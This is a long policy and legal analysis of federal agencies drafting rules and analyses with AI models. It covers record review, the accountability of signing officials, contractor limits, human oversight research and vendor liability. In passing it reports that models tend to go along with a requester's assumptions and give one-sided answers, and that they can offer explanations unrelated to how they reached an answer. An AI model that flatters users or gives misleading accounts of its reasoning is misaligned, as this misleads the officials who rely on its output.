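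This conclusion is too broad, though the truckers' case gives it some support, since the agency there lost partly for leaving steps of its method unexplained. Whether an agency must explain the model depends on what the model did. Suppose it found the baler survey and an economist then read the right row. The reason for the injury rate is the survey, which anyone can open, so how the economist found it is irrelevant. The same goes for a paragraph of legal reasoning that a model wrote and a lawyer checked against the statute. Courts judge the reasons the agency published, and a good reason is still good if software wrote it.

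This reply also explains why the HHS citations were so damaging. They were worthless whether a model or an intern had made them up, and Cooper did not need to know which.

The objection is much stronger where the model's output is the evidence. An agency might ask a model to estimate how many firms a rule will affect, or to judge whether 50,000 comments support it, and then publish the answer with no independent source behind it. Nobody outside the agency could retrace how the model reached that answer. Critics of the EPA's power-sector model could dispute its assumptions about fuel prices and growth rates, but a language model has no such list of assumptions. If asked to justify its answer, it may give a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it produced the answer.

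Even without looking inside the model, the agency can have people classify a random sample of the comments by hand, compare their labels with the model's, and publish the error rate and the instructions. Scientists defend instruments and surveys in a similar way. If 1,000 hand-checked comments showed that the model was right 97% of the time and that its errors didn't favour either side, a judge would have evidence to review. If the agency had only the model's answer, it would be relying on a number it couldn't defend, which the reasoning in Appalachian Power counts against.

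Judges defer to agencies on technical questions because agencies are supposed to have experts. That reason would be weaker if the expertise came from a general-purpose commercial model and the agency's own specialists had left. A challenger might then use five bad citations out of seven to persuade a judge to examine the rest of the rule more closely.

### Whether prompts belong in the record

Courts review a decision on its administrative record. Unless that record includes the prompts and logs, challengers see only the finished text, not the model's input or its output before anyone edited it.

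Agencies have a serious argument for leaving AI chat logs out of the administrative record. In Oceana v. Ross (2019), the appeals court in Washington held that documents showing an agency's internal deliberations, such as staff drafts, generally aren't part of the record. The rationale is that officials should be able to propose bad ideas in private and answer only for what they publish. A chat in which an employee tries four versions of a paragraph looks a lot like a draft. Logs could also add thousands of irrelevant pages.

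The argument for including prompts comes from the truckers' case. A prompt that tells a model how to sort comments, or what counts as an unnecessary regulation, is much more like the equations in a crash-risk model than a draft. If HUD repealed rules on SweetREX's recommendations, the tool's prompts could show that the model had weighed a factor Congress did not want considered, one of the failures listed in State Farm.

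An agency could reasonably include a prompt in the record if an outsider would need it to check a claim in the published rule. It would leave out a request to shorten a preamble, but include instructions that produced a published count, ranking or estimate, together with the model's name and version. Some cases would still be disputed, chiefly those where a model picked which evidence the staff saw, because the final text would not show that the model had missed a study.

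Since Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe (1971), challengers have generally needed a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour before a judge will let them look behind the record by questioning officials. Judges presume that officials did their duty, though *The "Presumption of Regularity" in Trump Administration Litigation (5th edition)* (Goodman, Watt and Morganstein-Foley, 2026) documents that some have withheld this presumption in suits against the Trump administration. But in Department of Commerce v. New York (2019), after a lower court had allowed evidence from outside the record, the Supreme Court rejected the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census as contrived. Citations to studies that don't exist might persuade some judges to let challengers ask how those citations got into the record.

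None of this helps if nobody kept the logs or if only a consulting firm has them. The agency still bears the risk. If a challenger disputes a figure and the agency can't explain how its contractor arrived at it, the agency loses on that point. It therefore has good reason to ask for the contractor's underlying work before accepting the report, although federal purchasing rules may limit what it can get.

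### What lawsuits miss

Judges review only the errors that someone brings to them. A challenger needs an injury from the decision, money for lawyers and a reason to go looking. The HHS plaintiffs had all three, and a lawyer to look up every citation. The baler manufacturer would have them too, because the wrong injury rate cost its customers money. But if a model understated injuries on another machine and the agency shelved a worthwhile safety rule as a result, the people harmed would be workers who haven't been hurt yet and have never heard of the analysis. Courts are also much more reluctant to review an agency's decision not to act.

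Invented articles are also easy to catch. Anyone with a search engine can find out that a study doesn't exist, but spotting a misread table requires opening the source and understanding it. Challenges will therefore tend to turn up the crudest mistakes, which will probably become rarer as models improve and agencies learn to check references.

Even a quick ruling may come too late to prevent some of the harm. HHS ended the grants on 26 June, effective immediately, and Cooper ruled 54 days later. By mid-July the Planned Parenthood affiliate had announced ten layoffs, including an educator who had worked there for almost 30 years. King County warned that it had about two months of money left to finish a study that had already run for three years. The injunction did not restore any of this funding. The APA generally doesn't provide damages, so even employers who had bought baler sensors because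 of a faulty rule could not use the Act to recover the cost from the agency.

A court's ruling often doesn't change the policy for long, either. The trucking agency brought back both provisions within months of losing in 2007, with more explanation, much as the EPA had kept its growth figures. In October 2025 another judge in Washington struck down an earlier set of conditions on the same HHS teen pregnancy grants, partly because HHS had offered no evidence for them. HHS did not appeal, and in June 2026 it issued many of the same conditions again, some word for word, now with citations.

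A lawsuit may also leave the source of an error unknown. HHS defended its policy in court without explaining who wrote the citations or with what tool, so nobody outside the department can tell which of its other documents have the same source.

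## Does the official who signs the decision answer for its errors?

Agencies had to defend their decisions on the truckers' rule and the teen pregnancy grants. An official who signs a rule has less to answer for. They are legally expected to have considered the evidence, but courts almost never check, and an official who signs a faulty analysis in good faith is very unlikely to face personal consequences.

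### What a signature does

A draft has no legal force until someone with authority adopts it. Congress usually gives the power to make rules to the head of an agency, who may pass it to subordinates, so a challenger can question whether the signer held it. In Moose Jooce v. FDA (2020), vaping businesses challenged the rule that brought e-cigarettes under tobacco regulation. They argued that the associate commissioner of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) who issued it lacked the power to do so, because the Constitution reserves that power for properly appointed officers. The federal appeals court in Washington let the rule stand because the head of the FDA had later ratified it.

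The signer must also think about the decision. That principle comes from a long dispute over the fees that livestock brokers could charge at the Kansas City stockyards. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Agriculture, set maximum rates in 1933, and the brokers complained that he had neither heard nor read the evidence. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that this, if true, would make the order invalid, because "the one who decides must hear." Staff could still collect the evidence and analyse it for him. The Court also refused to treat the Secretary's own account of his procedure as conclusive.

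Wallace then had to testify. He had read parts of the bulky record to get the general sense of it, read the brokers' briefs and a transcript of the oral argument, and talked to his staff. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Morgan v. United States* (1938) voided the order, though mainly because the department had never shown the brokers the findings its staff proposed. Wallace set rates for the same period again, and a lower court let the brokers' lawyers question him at length about how much of the record he had studied. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court held that he should never have had to answer those questions. Justice Felix Frankfurter compared him to a judge, who cannot be cross-examined about how he reached a judgment.

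So the official who signs has a duty, but outsiders usually can't investigate whether the signer met it. Under the presumption of regularity, judges assume that officials did their jobs properly unless there is clear evidence to the contrary. Courts usually cite United States v. Chemical Foundation (1926), in which the government tried and failed to undo a wartime sale of seized German patents by arguing that its own officials had been misled.

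The Morgan cases concerned hearings that resemble trials, and courts have asked even less of officials who sign general rules. In National Nutritional Foods Association v. FDA (1974), opponents of new vitamin rules wanted to question an FDA commissioner who had signed them about two weeks after taking office and could hardly have read the objections. The federal appeals court in New York refused, holding that he needed only to have considered staff summaries of the objections and answers and discussed them with staff.

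By that standard, the official who signed the invented baler rule after reading a four-page briefing did nothing wrong. The standard is defensible because an agency head may sign dozens of long documents a year, and if every losing party could demand a deposition, officials would spend much of their time giving them.

The 1974 ruling assumes, however, that someone on the staff read the objections. A model can now write the summary that the official reads. Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, argue that an agency that merely approves such output has not acted "after consideration", as the APA requires. They point to DOGE's plan, which allowed a person 12 minutes to review an AI-written proposal to repeal a rule and about a hundredth of a second per public comment. They also rely on an appeals court's warning that an official who depends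 on "severely skewed" staff summaries may fail to consider the comments.

The argument is sound about the duty, but a breach is much harder to prove. A challenger would need evidence of how staff used the model, and without it the presumption of regularity works against the challenger. DOGE's slides show what it planned, but a judge would want to know what reviewers did on a particular rule. Ascher and Lewis call their analysis provisional and say that real human work on the draft would change it.

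### Why the official rarely pays

The Westfall Act, a 1988 statute, generally prevents a company that bought unnecessary baler sensors from suing the person who signed the rule. A claim that a federal employee was negligent on the job goes ahead against the United States instead. The government usually avoids paying too, because the Federal Tort Claims Act excludes claims based on policy judgements. It also excludes claims based on an employee's careful execution of a regulation, "whether or not such statute or regulation be valid". People can in theory sue officials personally for violating their constitutional rights, but the Supreme Court now allows almost no such suits, and a wrong injury rate wouldn't be a constitutional violation anyway.

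This protection exists for a good reason. A regulatory analysis can contain hundreds of figures, and few people would sign one if each error could cost them their savings. Officials might also avoid useful but controversial rules.

Knowingly making a false statement in a federal matter is still a crime, so an official who knew that a citation was invented would risk prosecution, while one who never checked it would not. That gives a cautious signer little reason to look closely, which is a bad incentive when the errors come from a tool that writes fluently whether or not it is right. The signer of a regulatory analysis also has no professional licence at stake, unlike an engineer, who can lose one for stamping an unsafe bridge design.

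Outside the courts, Congress can call officials to testify, an inspector general can investigate them, and a superior can dismiss them. This makes them accountable in Bovens's terms, but mostly to people who may have wanted the rule published quickly.

### Where drafting ends and deciding begins

An official's signature is meaningful only if the official still has something to decide when the draft arrives. Federal purchasing law is meant to ensure this by reserving inherently governmental functions for federal employees. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal purchasing, lists examples of these functions. As codified in March 2026, *7.503 Policy* included "determining the content and application of regulations". A second list, of work that contractors may generally do, includes services related to developing regulations.

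The Trump administration's overhaul of the FAR has changed the first of these. The example in the replacement text, *FAR Overhaul*, is "deciding the application of regulations", without the word "content". Agencies use the replacement text through class deviations, authorised departures from the standard rules. Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two* describes most of the rewrite as plain-language reorganisation that does not change the requirements. The council in charge proposed permanent rules in June 2026, including one for this part of the FAR, and was still working on the overhaul in October, according to Federal News Network's *In ‘unusual arrangement,’ Rhodes continues to drive FAR overhaul* (2026).

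The new wording probably doesn't let a contractor settle what a rule contains, although a literal reading would allow it as long as an official decides how to apply the rule. The list is not exhaustive, it still includes determining agency policy, and the content of a rule is policy. Congress also has its own definition in a 1998 statute, which the council can't repeal. ACUS quotes that definition as covering "the making of value judgments" in government decisions. But the text that contracting officers use has lost its clearest statement of the limit just as agencies begin to buy tools that can write a whole rule.

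Policy Letter 11-01, which the White House procurement office issued in 2011, gives a better test than either list. A contractor may develop options if an official can override its choices, but its product must not come so close to the final one that it effectively takes the decision away from the official. The aim, as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions*, is action based on "informed, independent judgments made by government officials". The letter also requires agencies to judge, case by case, whether they have enough staff of their own to understand what they need, formulate alternatives and manage the work product (Justia copy, 2011).

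Under this test, a consulting firm that gives the agency three versions of the baler rule, with the costs of each, is supporting a decision. A firm that delivers one finished rule and its justification to an office where nobody can rework them has probably made the decision. ICF advertises drafting of rule text and preambles "based on decisions and direction" from agency staff. That arrangement is permitted, but whether a given job fits it depends on how much direction the staff give.

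Under both versions of the list, only employees may draft congressional testimony and replies to Congress. Oddly, this means a contractor may draft a rule that affects a million workers but not the letter that explains it to a senator. Both versions also reserve accepting or rejecting a contractor's work for employees, so the agency could not leave the economist's ten-minute review of the baler survey to the firm.

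These rules fit software badly. They apply to "contracts for services", and it is debatable whether an ordinary chatbot subscription is one. When an agency sends the contracting officer the description of the work, it must also determine in writing that none of the work is inherently governmental. That timing is sensible for a consulting job, but when thousands of employees will use a subscription for years, nobody can know in advance what they will ask the model to do.

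### What contractors do in rulemaking

The best evidence on how agencies supervise outside drafters predates their use of language models. For *Final Report on Contractors in Rulemaking*, written for ACUS, Dooling and Potter (2022) interviewed 45 people: 27 rulemaking officials at six agencies, six contractors, and 12 oversight officials and scholars. They also surveyed agency staff about contractors' part in specific recent rules. They found interviewees through referrals from earlier ones, so the results may not represent the whole government, and they decline to estimate how common any practice is.

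The report found contractors essential at some agencies, occasionally useful at others, and kept away from rules elsewhere. One person quoted at its start described contractors as "feds—but in italics", while another could not think of a case in which a contractor had done more than clerical work. Potter told Federal News Network that some contractors also run surveys and draft replies to comments, and that their first drafts can cover the binding text as well as the preamble. Brookings found that the EPA was by far the biggest buyer of regulatory analysis and cost-benefit work.

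One official told the researchers that a contractor could do everything except push the "big red policymaking button". Potter said the line blurs in practice because contractors for understaffed agencies tend to take on one task after another. She said agency leaders sometimes sign off on a rule without knowing who worked on it. The study found no contractors breaking ethics rules, but it raised the concern that agencies often had no policy on what contractors could do or which meetings they could attend.

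In their later work, Dooling and Potter divide these firms into three types. Some do clerical work, some supply a single piece of expertise, and some place people inside the agency who act like staff. They call the last type "regulatory body shops" and consider them the real danger. Jotwell's review of the article reproduces their comparison, which rates expert contractors high on transparency and body shops low, even to people inside the agency. The review also describes what Dooling and Potter call a "doom loop", in which contractors keep rulemaking going, so leaders and Congress see no problem and the agency never rebuilds the staff it lost.

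One proposal is for Congress or OMB to make the drafting of rules inherently governmental, so that contractors could not do it. Such a ban would be clear and easy to enforce, but the agencies with the fewest staff would be the first to break it or to stop writing rules. ACUS instead gave milder advice, which agencies are free to ignore. It recommended written policies, disclosure of a contractor's role when the work comes close to policymaking, and contracts that let the agency meet its disclosure duties in court.

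### When a model does the drafting

An agency buys a commercial assistant much as it hires an expert contractor, as a defined product from a specialist, but uses it more like a body shop. Any employee can give it any task, it handles the comments as well as the preamble, and other people in the office may not know who used it. Body shop contractors who want to keep their contracts have reason to adopt the views of agency leaders, and language models similarly tend to go along with the assumptions in a request. An economist who asks either one for evidence that the sensors are worth the money may get a one-sided answer.

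A model is easier to supervise than a consultant in other ways. It owns no shares in companies that the decision affects. If the agency keeps the logs, a reviewer can see every instruction, which is rarely possible with a consultant's work. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* recommends that reviewers see the prompts and that staff ask a model the same question more than once, since differing answers are a warning. That check is harder with consultants, because few agencies would pay two firms to write the same analysis.

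The larger change is in the drafting. Someone who writes a first draft has to open the sources and finds out where the argument is weak. A reviewer can approve a good-looking paragraph without doing either. As Dooling puts it, "If you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking." Officials also skip the writing when a human contractor drafts the analysis, but then the contractor's analyst has at least done the thinking and can answer questions about it. Much therefore depends on how well people review text they did not write.

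### Do reviewers catch the errors?

Policymakers have long assumed that the official who signs a decision answers for its errors. Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the promise of oversight makes faulty tools look acceptable. Green proposed requiring agencies to show evidence that the oversight works before they adopt a tool. Karanicolas (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement*, a report for ACUS, similarly concluded that human review of automated decisions is "not always meaningful".

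The experiment closest to regulatory analysis is *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), by Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues, which recruited 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. One task gave them a spreadsheet and interview notes from a company and asked which of its brands to invest in. The spreadsheet alone pointed to the wrong brand, but details in the notes pointed to the right one. About 84% of those working without AI chose correctly, and those using GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to. Today's models would probably solve that case, but the consultants' behaviour is still informative because they had the correct evidence in front of them, as the baler analyst did, and many accepted a plausible wrong answer.

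Better models may make people check less. In another experiment, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua gave 181 professional recruiters AI recommendations about job applicants. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each application and judged applicants less accurately than those with the worse one.

Training may not stop people from relying on faulty AI advice. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of instruction in using AI. Each diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. That group averaged 73%, against 85% for the group with correct advice, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The study was small, and part of the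 gap reflects the help that correct advice gave the comparison group, not damage from the errors.

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports more encouraging results from three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. This is evidence against the idea that officials are especially prone to trust algorithms, but it doesn't show that they catch errors, since they might trust both algorithms and experts too much.

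The best evidence that review can work comes from De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020). *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* studied staff who screen reports of child abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The county's software estimated each child's risk, and a technical fault made it display some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overriding it needed a supervisor's approval. They had other information, including what the caller had told them, that could help them notice a wrong score.

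*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by about 0.23 standard deviations, which is a small effect. The combination did better than either alone where people were better at the task than the AI, and worse than the AI alone where the AI was better. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating content showed gains. These results give some support to drafting with a model, and much less to using a person as the safeguard on a judgement that the model makes better.

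None of these studies tested federal officials reviewing a draft rule, and most tested people for minutes or hours on tasks with one right answer. An agency has weeks to review a draft, several reviewers, and lawyers who expect a lawsuit. It also has deadlines and superiors who want the rule issued, which the experiments left out.

### When a signature amounts to a review

The easiest condition to verify is whether the reviewer had enough time. Suppose a draft contains 200 facts that someone could look up, and two are wrong. A reviewer who checks 20 at random has about a 19% chance of finding at least one error. To have a 90% chance, the reviewer would need to check 137, which takes about 23 hours at ten minutes each. Random checks can be used to estimate an error rate, but they are a poor way to find a single wrong number.

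Reviewers do much better if they start with the figures that determine the result. The net benefit of the baler rule depends on the number of workers, the injury rate, the share of injuries prevented, the value of preventing each one, and the yearly cost. Opening the sources for these five figures takes under an hour and would have exposed the error, though this method does not find what the model left out.

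Reviewers need expertise as well as time, because someone who knows the industry might notice, without opening any sources, that 4.5 injuries per 1,000 workers is high for balers. Agencies can make better use of that knowledge by asking for it early. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment with 199 people, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several ways of making participants think before accepting an AI's answer, such as having them decide first. These reduced overreliance more than the AI's explanations did, though participants liked the most effective designs least. An economist could write down a rough expected figure before reading the AI's draft, which would take very little time.

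Reviewers also need the material behind the draft. The screeners in Allegheny County could catch bad scores because they had the callers' accounts. An official who has only the briefing can check whether it is consistent, but a consistent briefing can still be wrong. If a contractor supplied the analysis, the agency needs the sources, along with the prompts and answers for any figure a model produced. It also helps if each check carries the name of someone other than the signer. Federal AI policy requires agencies to name officials for high-impact uses, but this does not cover tools that an agency has put in a lower category.

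The hardest condition to meet is that objecting should take no more effort than agreeing. SweetREX made it quicker for HUD staff to agree than to object. In an experiment with 2,784 people who checked AI suggestions, Beck and colleagues (2025, *Bias in the Loop*) found that those who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error were more likely to accept wrong suggestions. An agency can balance the effort by requiring a short reason for agreement too, such as the page of the source that supports a figure.

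Deadlines can deter objections just as effectively. Under the Transportation Department's 30-day schedule, an economist who found the wrong row on day 29 would have to tell a superior that the rule would be late and that its benefits were half its costs.

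## Can the vendor be made to pay?

If an economist finds the wrong row on day 29, the agency can still refuse to pay for the report. Once the agency accepts the report, its claims against the consulting firm become much weaker. Its claims against the company that trained the model are weak from the start, and employers who bought sensors because of the rule will usually have no claim against either company.

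### What an agency can demand from its contractor

Under contract clauses that agencies have used for decades, a contractor may deliver only work that meets the contract, and the agency may inspect the work and reject what falls short. To reject it, the contracting officer has to name a requirement that the work fails, which can be hard when the problem is a wrong number. If a contract requires only "a cost-benefit analysis," the agency is entitled to competent professional work, not to a guarantee that each figure is right. Rejection is easy if the contract requires every figure to match its cited source.

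If the agency rejects part of a fixed-price report, the firm must redo that part at its own expense. If the agency buys analysts' hours instead of a finished product, the usual clause gives it only six months from acceptance to demand a correction, and the firm may still bill for the extra hours, minus its profit.

Sometimes a corrected report is no use, because the agency has already published the rule. The agency can then ask for some of its money back, but it must show how much less the faulty report was worth than a sound one. The firm would argue that one bad cell in a spreadsheet of hundreds hardly matters. The agency would reply that it had bought a conclusion and the bad cell reversed it. The refund might be 1% of the fee by the firm's reasoning and all of it by the agency's. Consulting firms have sometimes ended such disputes with a partial refund and no lawsuit.

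An agency can also terminate a contract for cause if the contractor fails to perform. It then owes nothing for work it hasn't accepted, and it can often charge the contractor for the extra cost of a replacement. If a judge later finds that the agency lacked cause, the law treats the termination as one for the government's convenience, and the agency pays for the work already done. Once the firm has delivered its last report, the agency has nothing left to terminate. Cancelling a software subscription stops future payments but doesn't recover past ones.

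To recover damages, the agency must prove that the firm broke the contract, that the breach caused a loss the firm could have foreseen, and how large the loss was. The agency can recover only its own losses, such as the price of a second study or the staff time needed to redo the rule. Recovering even these is doubtful in a commercial purchase, because once the agency has accepted the work, the standard clause frees the firm from consequential damages (losses that follow indirectly from a defect) unless it gave an express warranty.

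Acceptance is the agency's act of taking the work as satisfying the contract. An agency can accept a report without meaning to, because paying for it and using it may be enough. After that, the agency generally keeps a claim only if the defect was latent, meaning a reasonable inspection would not have found it, or if the contractor committed fraud or made a mistake so gross that the law treats it like fraud. The agency has to prove that one of these exceptions applies. The clause for commercial purchases is slightly more favorable to the agency, and allows a claim within a reasonable time after the agency discovered or should have discovered the defect.

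The agency can demand the money without first going to court. Under the Contract Disputes Act of 1978, its contracting officer does this in a written decision, which the contractor can appeal to a board or to the Court of Federal Claims. The government has six years to make its claim, and it can often deduct the sum from other payments it owes the company.

### When a wrong figure becomes a false claim

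The False Claims Act has the heaviest penalties. A company that knowingly bills the government under false pretenses owes three times the government's loss, plus more than $14,000 for each false invoice. Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered, usually 15% to 30%. A December 2024 statute lets agencies pursue claims of up to $1 million themselves.

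"Knowingly" covers actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, but not honest or merely careless mistakes. The falsehood must also matter to the government's decision to pay. In Universal Health Services v. Escobar (2016), the Supreme Court said that if the government pays in full while actually knowing that the contractor broke a requirement, that is strong evidence that the requirement didn't matter. Accepting the work therefore weakens a fraud case only to the extent that the agency knew about the violation. If an official knows that a firm drafts with a chatbot and keeps approving its invoices, the government will find it hard to argue later that it would have refused to pay.

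Most model errors will not meet this standard, because nobody at the firm noticed them. The plausible cases involve false statements about how the work was done, such as billing 60 hours of analyst research that a model did in two minutes, or certifying that a person had checked every source when no one had.

### What model developers promise

An agency that buys a model itself usually gets terms close to the vendor's commercial ones, which federal purchasing rules favour. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, keeps a schedule of approved vendors with preset terms, and added OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to it in August 2025. Without the schedule, agencies would ordinarily spend months negotiating their own terms, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Get Approval for Civilian Contracts* (2025).

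Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which cover ordinary business customers, warn that factual statements in a model's output "should not be relied upon without independently checking their accuracy". Customers must pass this warning on to their own users. A July 2025 version for federal buyers keeps the same sentence. OpenAI's December 2024 agreement for federal buyers makes the agency "solely responsible" for judging whether output is accurate. Both companies supply the service "as is".

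| Subject | Ordinary business customers | Federal agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | No promise that output is accurate | The same |
| What the developer will cover | Claims that the service infringes someone's intellectual property | The same, but the Justice Department keeps its right to run the defence |
| What the customer must cover | Claims over its own data and over misuse, among others | No duty to indemnify, though OpenAI requires payment for some losses once a court finds the agency liable |
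| Most the developer can owe | Fees from the previous 12 months, with exceptions | The same formula, with somewhat different exceptions |
| Disputes | Private arbitration | Contract Disputes Act |

Indemnifying someone means promising to cover claims that others bring against them. Federal law changes the third row because the Anti-Deficiency Act forbids officials to commit money that Congress hasn't provided, as an open-ended indemnity would. Arbitration doesn't apply either, because a separate statute governs disputes with an agency.

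The federal versions also contain exceptions for fraud. But the first and fourth rows, which matter most when a number is wrong, are almost unchanged. OpenAI's ordinary terms have also changed little. An OpenAI agreement from May 2025 has the 12-month cap and a bar on indirect damages, and ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' terms, records both in the version dated January 2026.

Anthropic gives federal buyers one extra promise, a warranty that it developed the service, and intends it to operate, in line with its model cards. A model card is a developer's published description of a model, including its tests and known weaknesses. The warranty is less useful than it looks for making Anthropic pay for an error, because a model that misreads a document still matches a card that lists misreading documents as a weakness. It could help an agency that received a model quite unlike the one in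 the card.

The cap can be tiny. The reseller Carahsoft offered Claude, Anthropic's model, to federal agencies for $1 through September 2026. Anthropic's cap is what the reseller paid it for the agency's use over 12 months, so an agency that bought nothing else might have been able to recover only about a dollar. GSA (2025) announced a price of $0.47 per agency for Google's offer. That rate covered the first 12 months for agencies that bought by 30 September (Khalsa, 2026, *Transforming Federal AI Adoption*), so a cap calculated the same way would be 47 cents.

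### Why the public usually can't sue the vendor

The employers who bought sensors for their balers have lost far more than the agency has, but they have no contract with the consulting firm, and courts rarely let outsiders enforce a government contract. In Astra USA v. Santa Clara County (2011), clinics sued drug companies for charging more than the companies' contracts with the government allowed. The Supreme Court ruled that the clinics could not sue, even though the price limits existed for their benefit. OpenAI's federal agreement explicitly states that nobody other than the parties gains rights under it.

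Negligence law generally doesn't let the employers recover their losses either. In most states, a company whose carelessness costs a stranger money, without injuring anyone or damaging property, owes that stranger nothing. There is an exception for professional information, but it generally protects people whom the supplier meant to guide and who relied on what it told them. The employers were obeying a rule, not relying on the report, and most of them had probably never heard of the firm that did the calculations. The firm would also argue that the agency made its own decision to adopt the rule. People whose benefits were wrongly cut by a vendor's system have a more direct connection to the vendor, and some have sued.

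The limit on suing for financial losses would not apply to a worker who lost a hand because a bad analysis led an agency to drop a safety rule. The worker would still have to show that the firm owed a duty to people it had never dealt with, and that the agency would have issued the rule if the analysis had been right. The second would be nearly impossible to prove. The worker also could not sue the United States for the firm's mistake, because the Federal Tort Claims Act covers negligence by federal employees but not by contractors.

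### Defences for companies that work for the government

If a claim did get this far, the firm might argue that it was only doing the government's work. This defence has two versions, and neither applies well to a bad analysis.

The older defence comes from Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co. (1940). A company building dikes in the Missouri River for the government washed away almost 100 acres of a family's farmland. The Supreme Court held that the company wasn't liable, because the government had validly authorised the work and the company had stayed within its instructions.

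In Campbell-Ewald v. Gomez (2016), the Court held that a contractor loses that protection when it breaks both federal law and the government's explicit instructions. The Navy had hired an advertising agency to send recruiting texts to people who had agreed to receive them, but the texts also reached people who hadn't. Using a subcontractor to send the messages did not shield the agency from liability.

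The newest case is GEO Group v. Menocal, which the Court decided on 25 February 2026. GEO runs a private immigration detention centre in Colorado. Former detainees sued over a policy that made them clean without pay under threat of up to 72 hours in solitary confinement, and over other work that paid $1 a day. GEO argued that its government contract protected it, but the trial judge found nothing in the contract requiring GEO to adopt these policies. GEO appealed before trial.

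All nine justices ruled against GEO. Justice Elena Kagan's opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, explained that Yearsley gives a contractor a defence, a way of showing that it acted lawfully, and not an immunity from suit. A contractor that loses this argument before trial therefore cannot appeal until after the trial. According to FBT Gibbons' *A Shield, Not an Escape Hatch*, contractors had long relied on Yearsley to avoid liability for conduct the government told them to carry out. They still can, but they may now have to pay for a trial first, which gives claimants more leverage in settlement talks. Sacilotto, Walsh and Obermeier (2026), in *How Justices' GEO Ruling Resets Gov't Contractor Litigation*, expect the decision to affect how contractors price risk and think it invites a closer look at the Boyle defence.

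Boyle v. United Technologies (1988) concerned a Marine helicopter co-pilot who drowned because the escape hatch opened outwards against the water. The Supreme Court held that the maker of military equipment is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the maker warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government didn't. Lower courts disagree on how far Boyle applies beyond military equipment, so it may not protect a vendor whose AI model drafts a civilian cost-benefit study.

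In the baler example, both defences would probably fail. The agency told the firm to estimate benefits, but it did not tell it to use 4.5. Yearsley would be a good defence if an official had supplied that figure and ordered the firm to use it. Boyle would probably fail because the agency approved no specification for the injury rate. The model developer would have an even weaker defence, because it knew that its model misread scanned tables and warned nobody.

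This doesn't help the employers much. The defences matter only to someone who already has a valid claim.

### Why the developer is harder to reach than the contractor

An agency that hires a consulting firm has a contract only with that firm. If the firm's analyst used a commercial AI assistant, the agency can demand a corrected report from the firm, and the firm can then complain to the software company or the developer. But under their standard terms, the firm should have checked the output, can recover at most a year's fees, and has to argue its case in private arbitration.

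The customer may even have to pay the vendor. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement requires customers to cover third-party claims that relate to "Customer Content", which OpenAI's federal agreement defines as inputs and outputs. If a baler owner managed to sue OpenAI over a wrong figure in an answer, the consulting firm that got the answer might have to pay OpenAI's costs. The exception is OpenAI's intellectual property promise, which its *Service Terms* extend to claims over enterprise customers' use or distribution of output.

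Buying directly brings the agency only somewhat closer to the developer. Anthropic's federal terms run between Anthropic and the agency, but the order and payments go through a reseller, which holds the GSA schedule contract. A contracting officer's demand for money would probably go to the reseller, which didn't build the model. The arrangement can also end abruptly. GSA removed Anthropic from the schedule on 27 February under a presidential directive, then reversed this after a court paused the directive a month later (GSA 2026).

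A contract clause that GSA brought into force on 19 October 2026 may make it somewhat easier to hold vendors liable. *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) reports that the final text includes changes industry groups had asked for. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the June draft required contractors to write certain duties into their agreements with the model's developer. The draft also made a contractor liable for the reasonable cost of removing a system, but only if the agency terminated the contract because the contractor had failed to fix a breach of the clause's "unbiased AI principles" after written notice. Those principles require a model to be truthful, but a single misread table would be weak grounds for such a notice.

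The other difficulty is proof. To blame the developer, someone has to show the prompt and the model's output, and in the baler case the analyst saved neither. The developer could reasonably suggest that the analyst misread the table without the model's involvement.

### Who could claim over the wrong injury rate?

Suppose the agency paid the consulting firm a fixed $300,000 for the baler report, and the firm paid $12,000 a year for its AI assistant.

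| Claim | What the claimant must prove | What probably defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Agency against the firm, for a refund | The report failed a contract requirement | The agency accepted it, and opening the survey would have exposed the error |
| Agency against the firm, for the cost of redoing the rule | The error caused a foreseeable loss | The bar on consequential damages after acceptance |
| Government against the firm, under the False Claims Act | The firm knew, or recklessly ignored, that it was billing on false terms | Nobody noticed the error, and the contract didn't require source checks |
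| Agency against the developer, for breach of contract | The developer broke a promise to the agency | They have no contract |
| Firm against the developer, for its own losses | The developer broke its terms | It never promised accuracy, and the cap is $12,000 |
| Employers against the firm or the developer, for negligence | The company owed them a duty and caused their loss | The loss is purely financial, and the agency made the decision |

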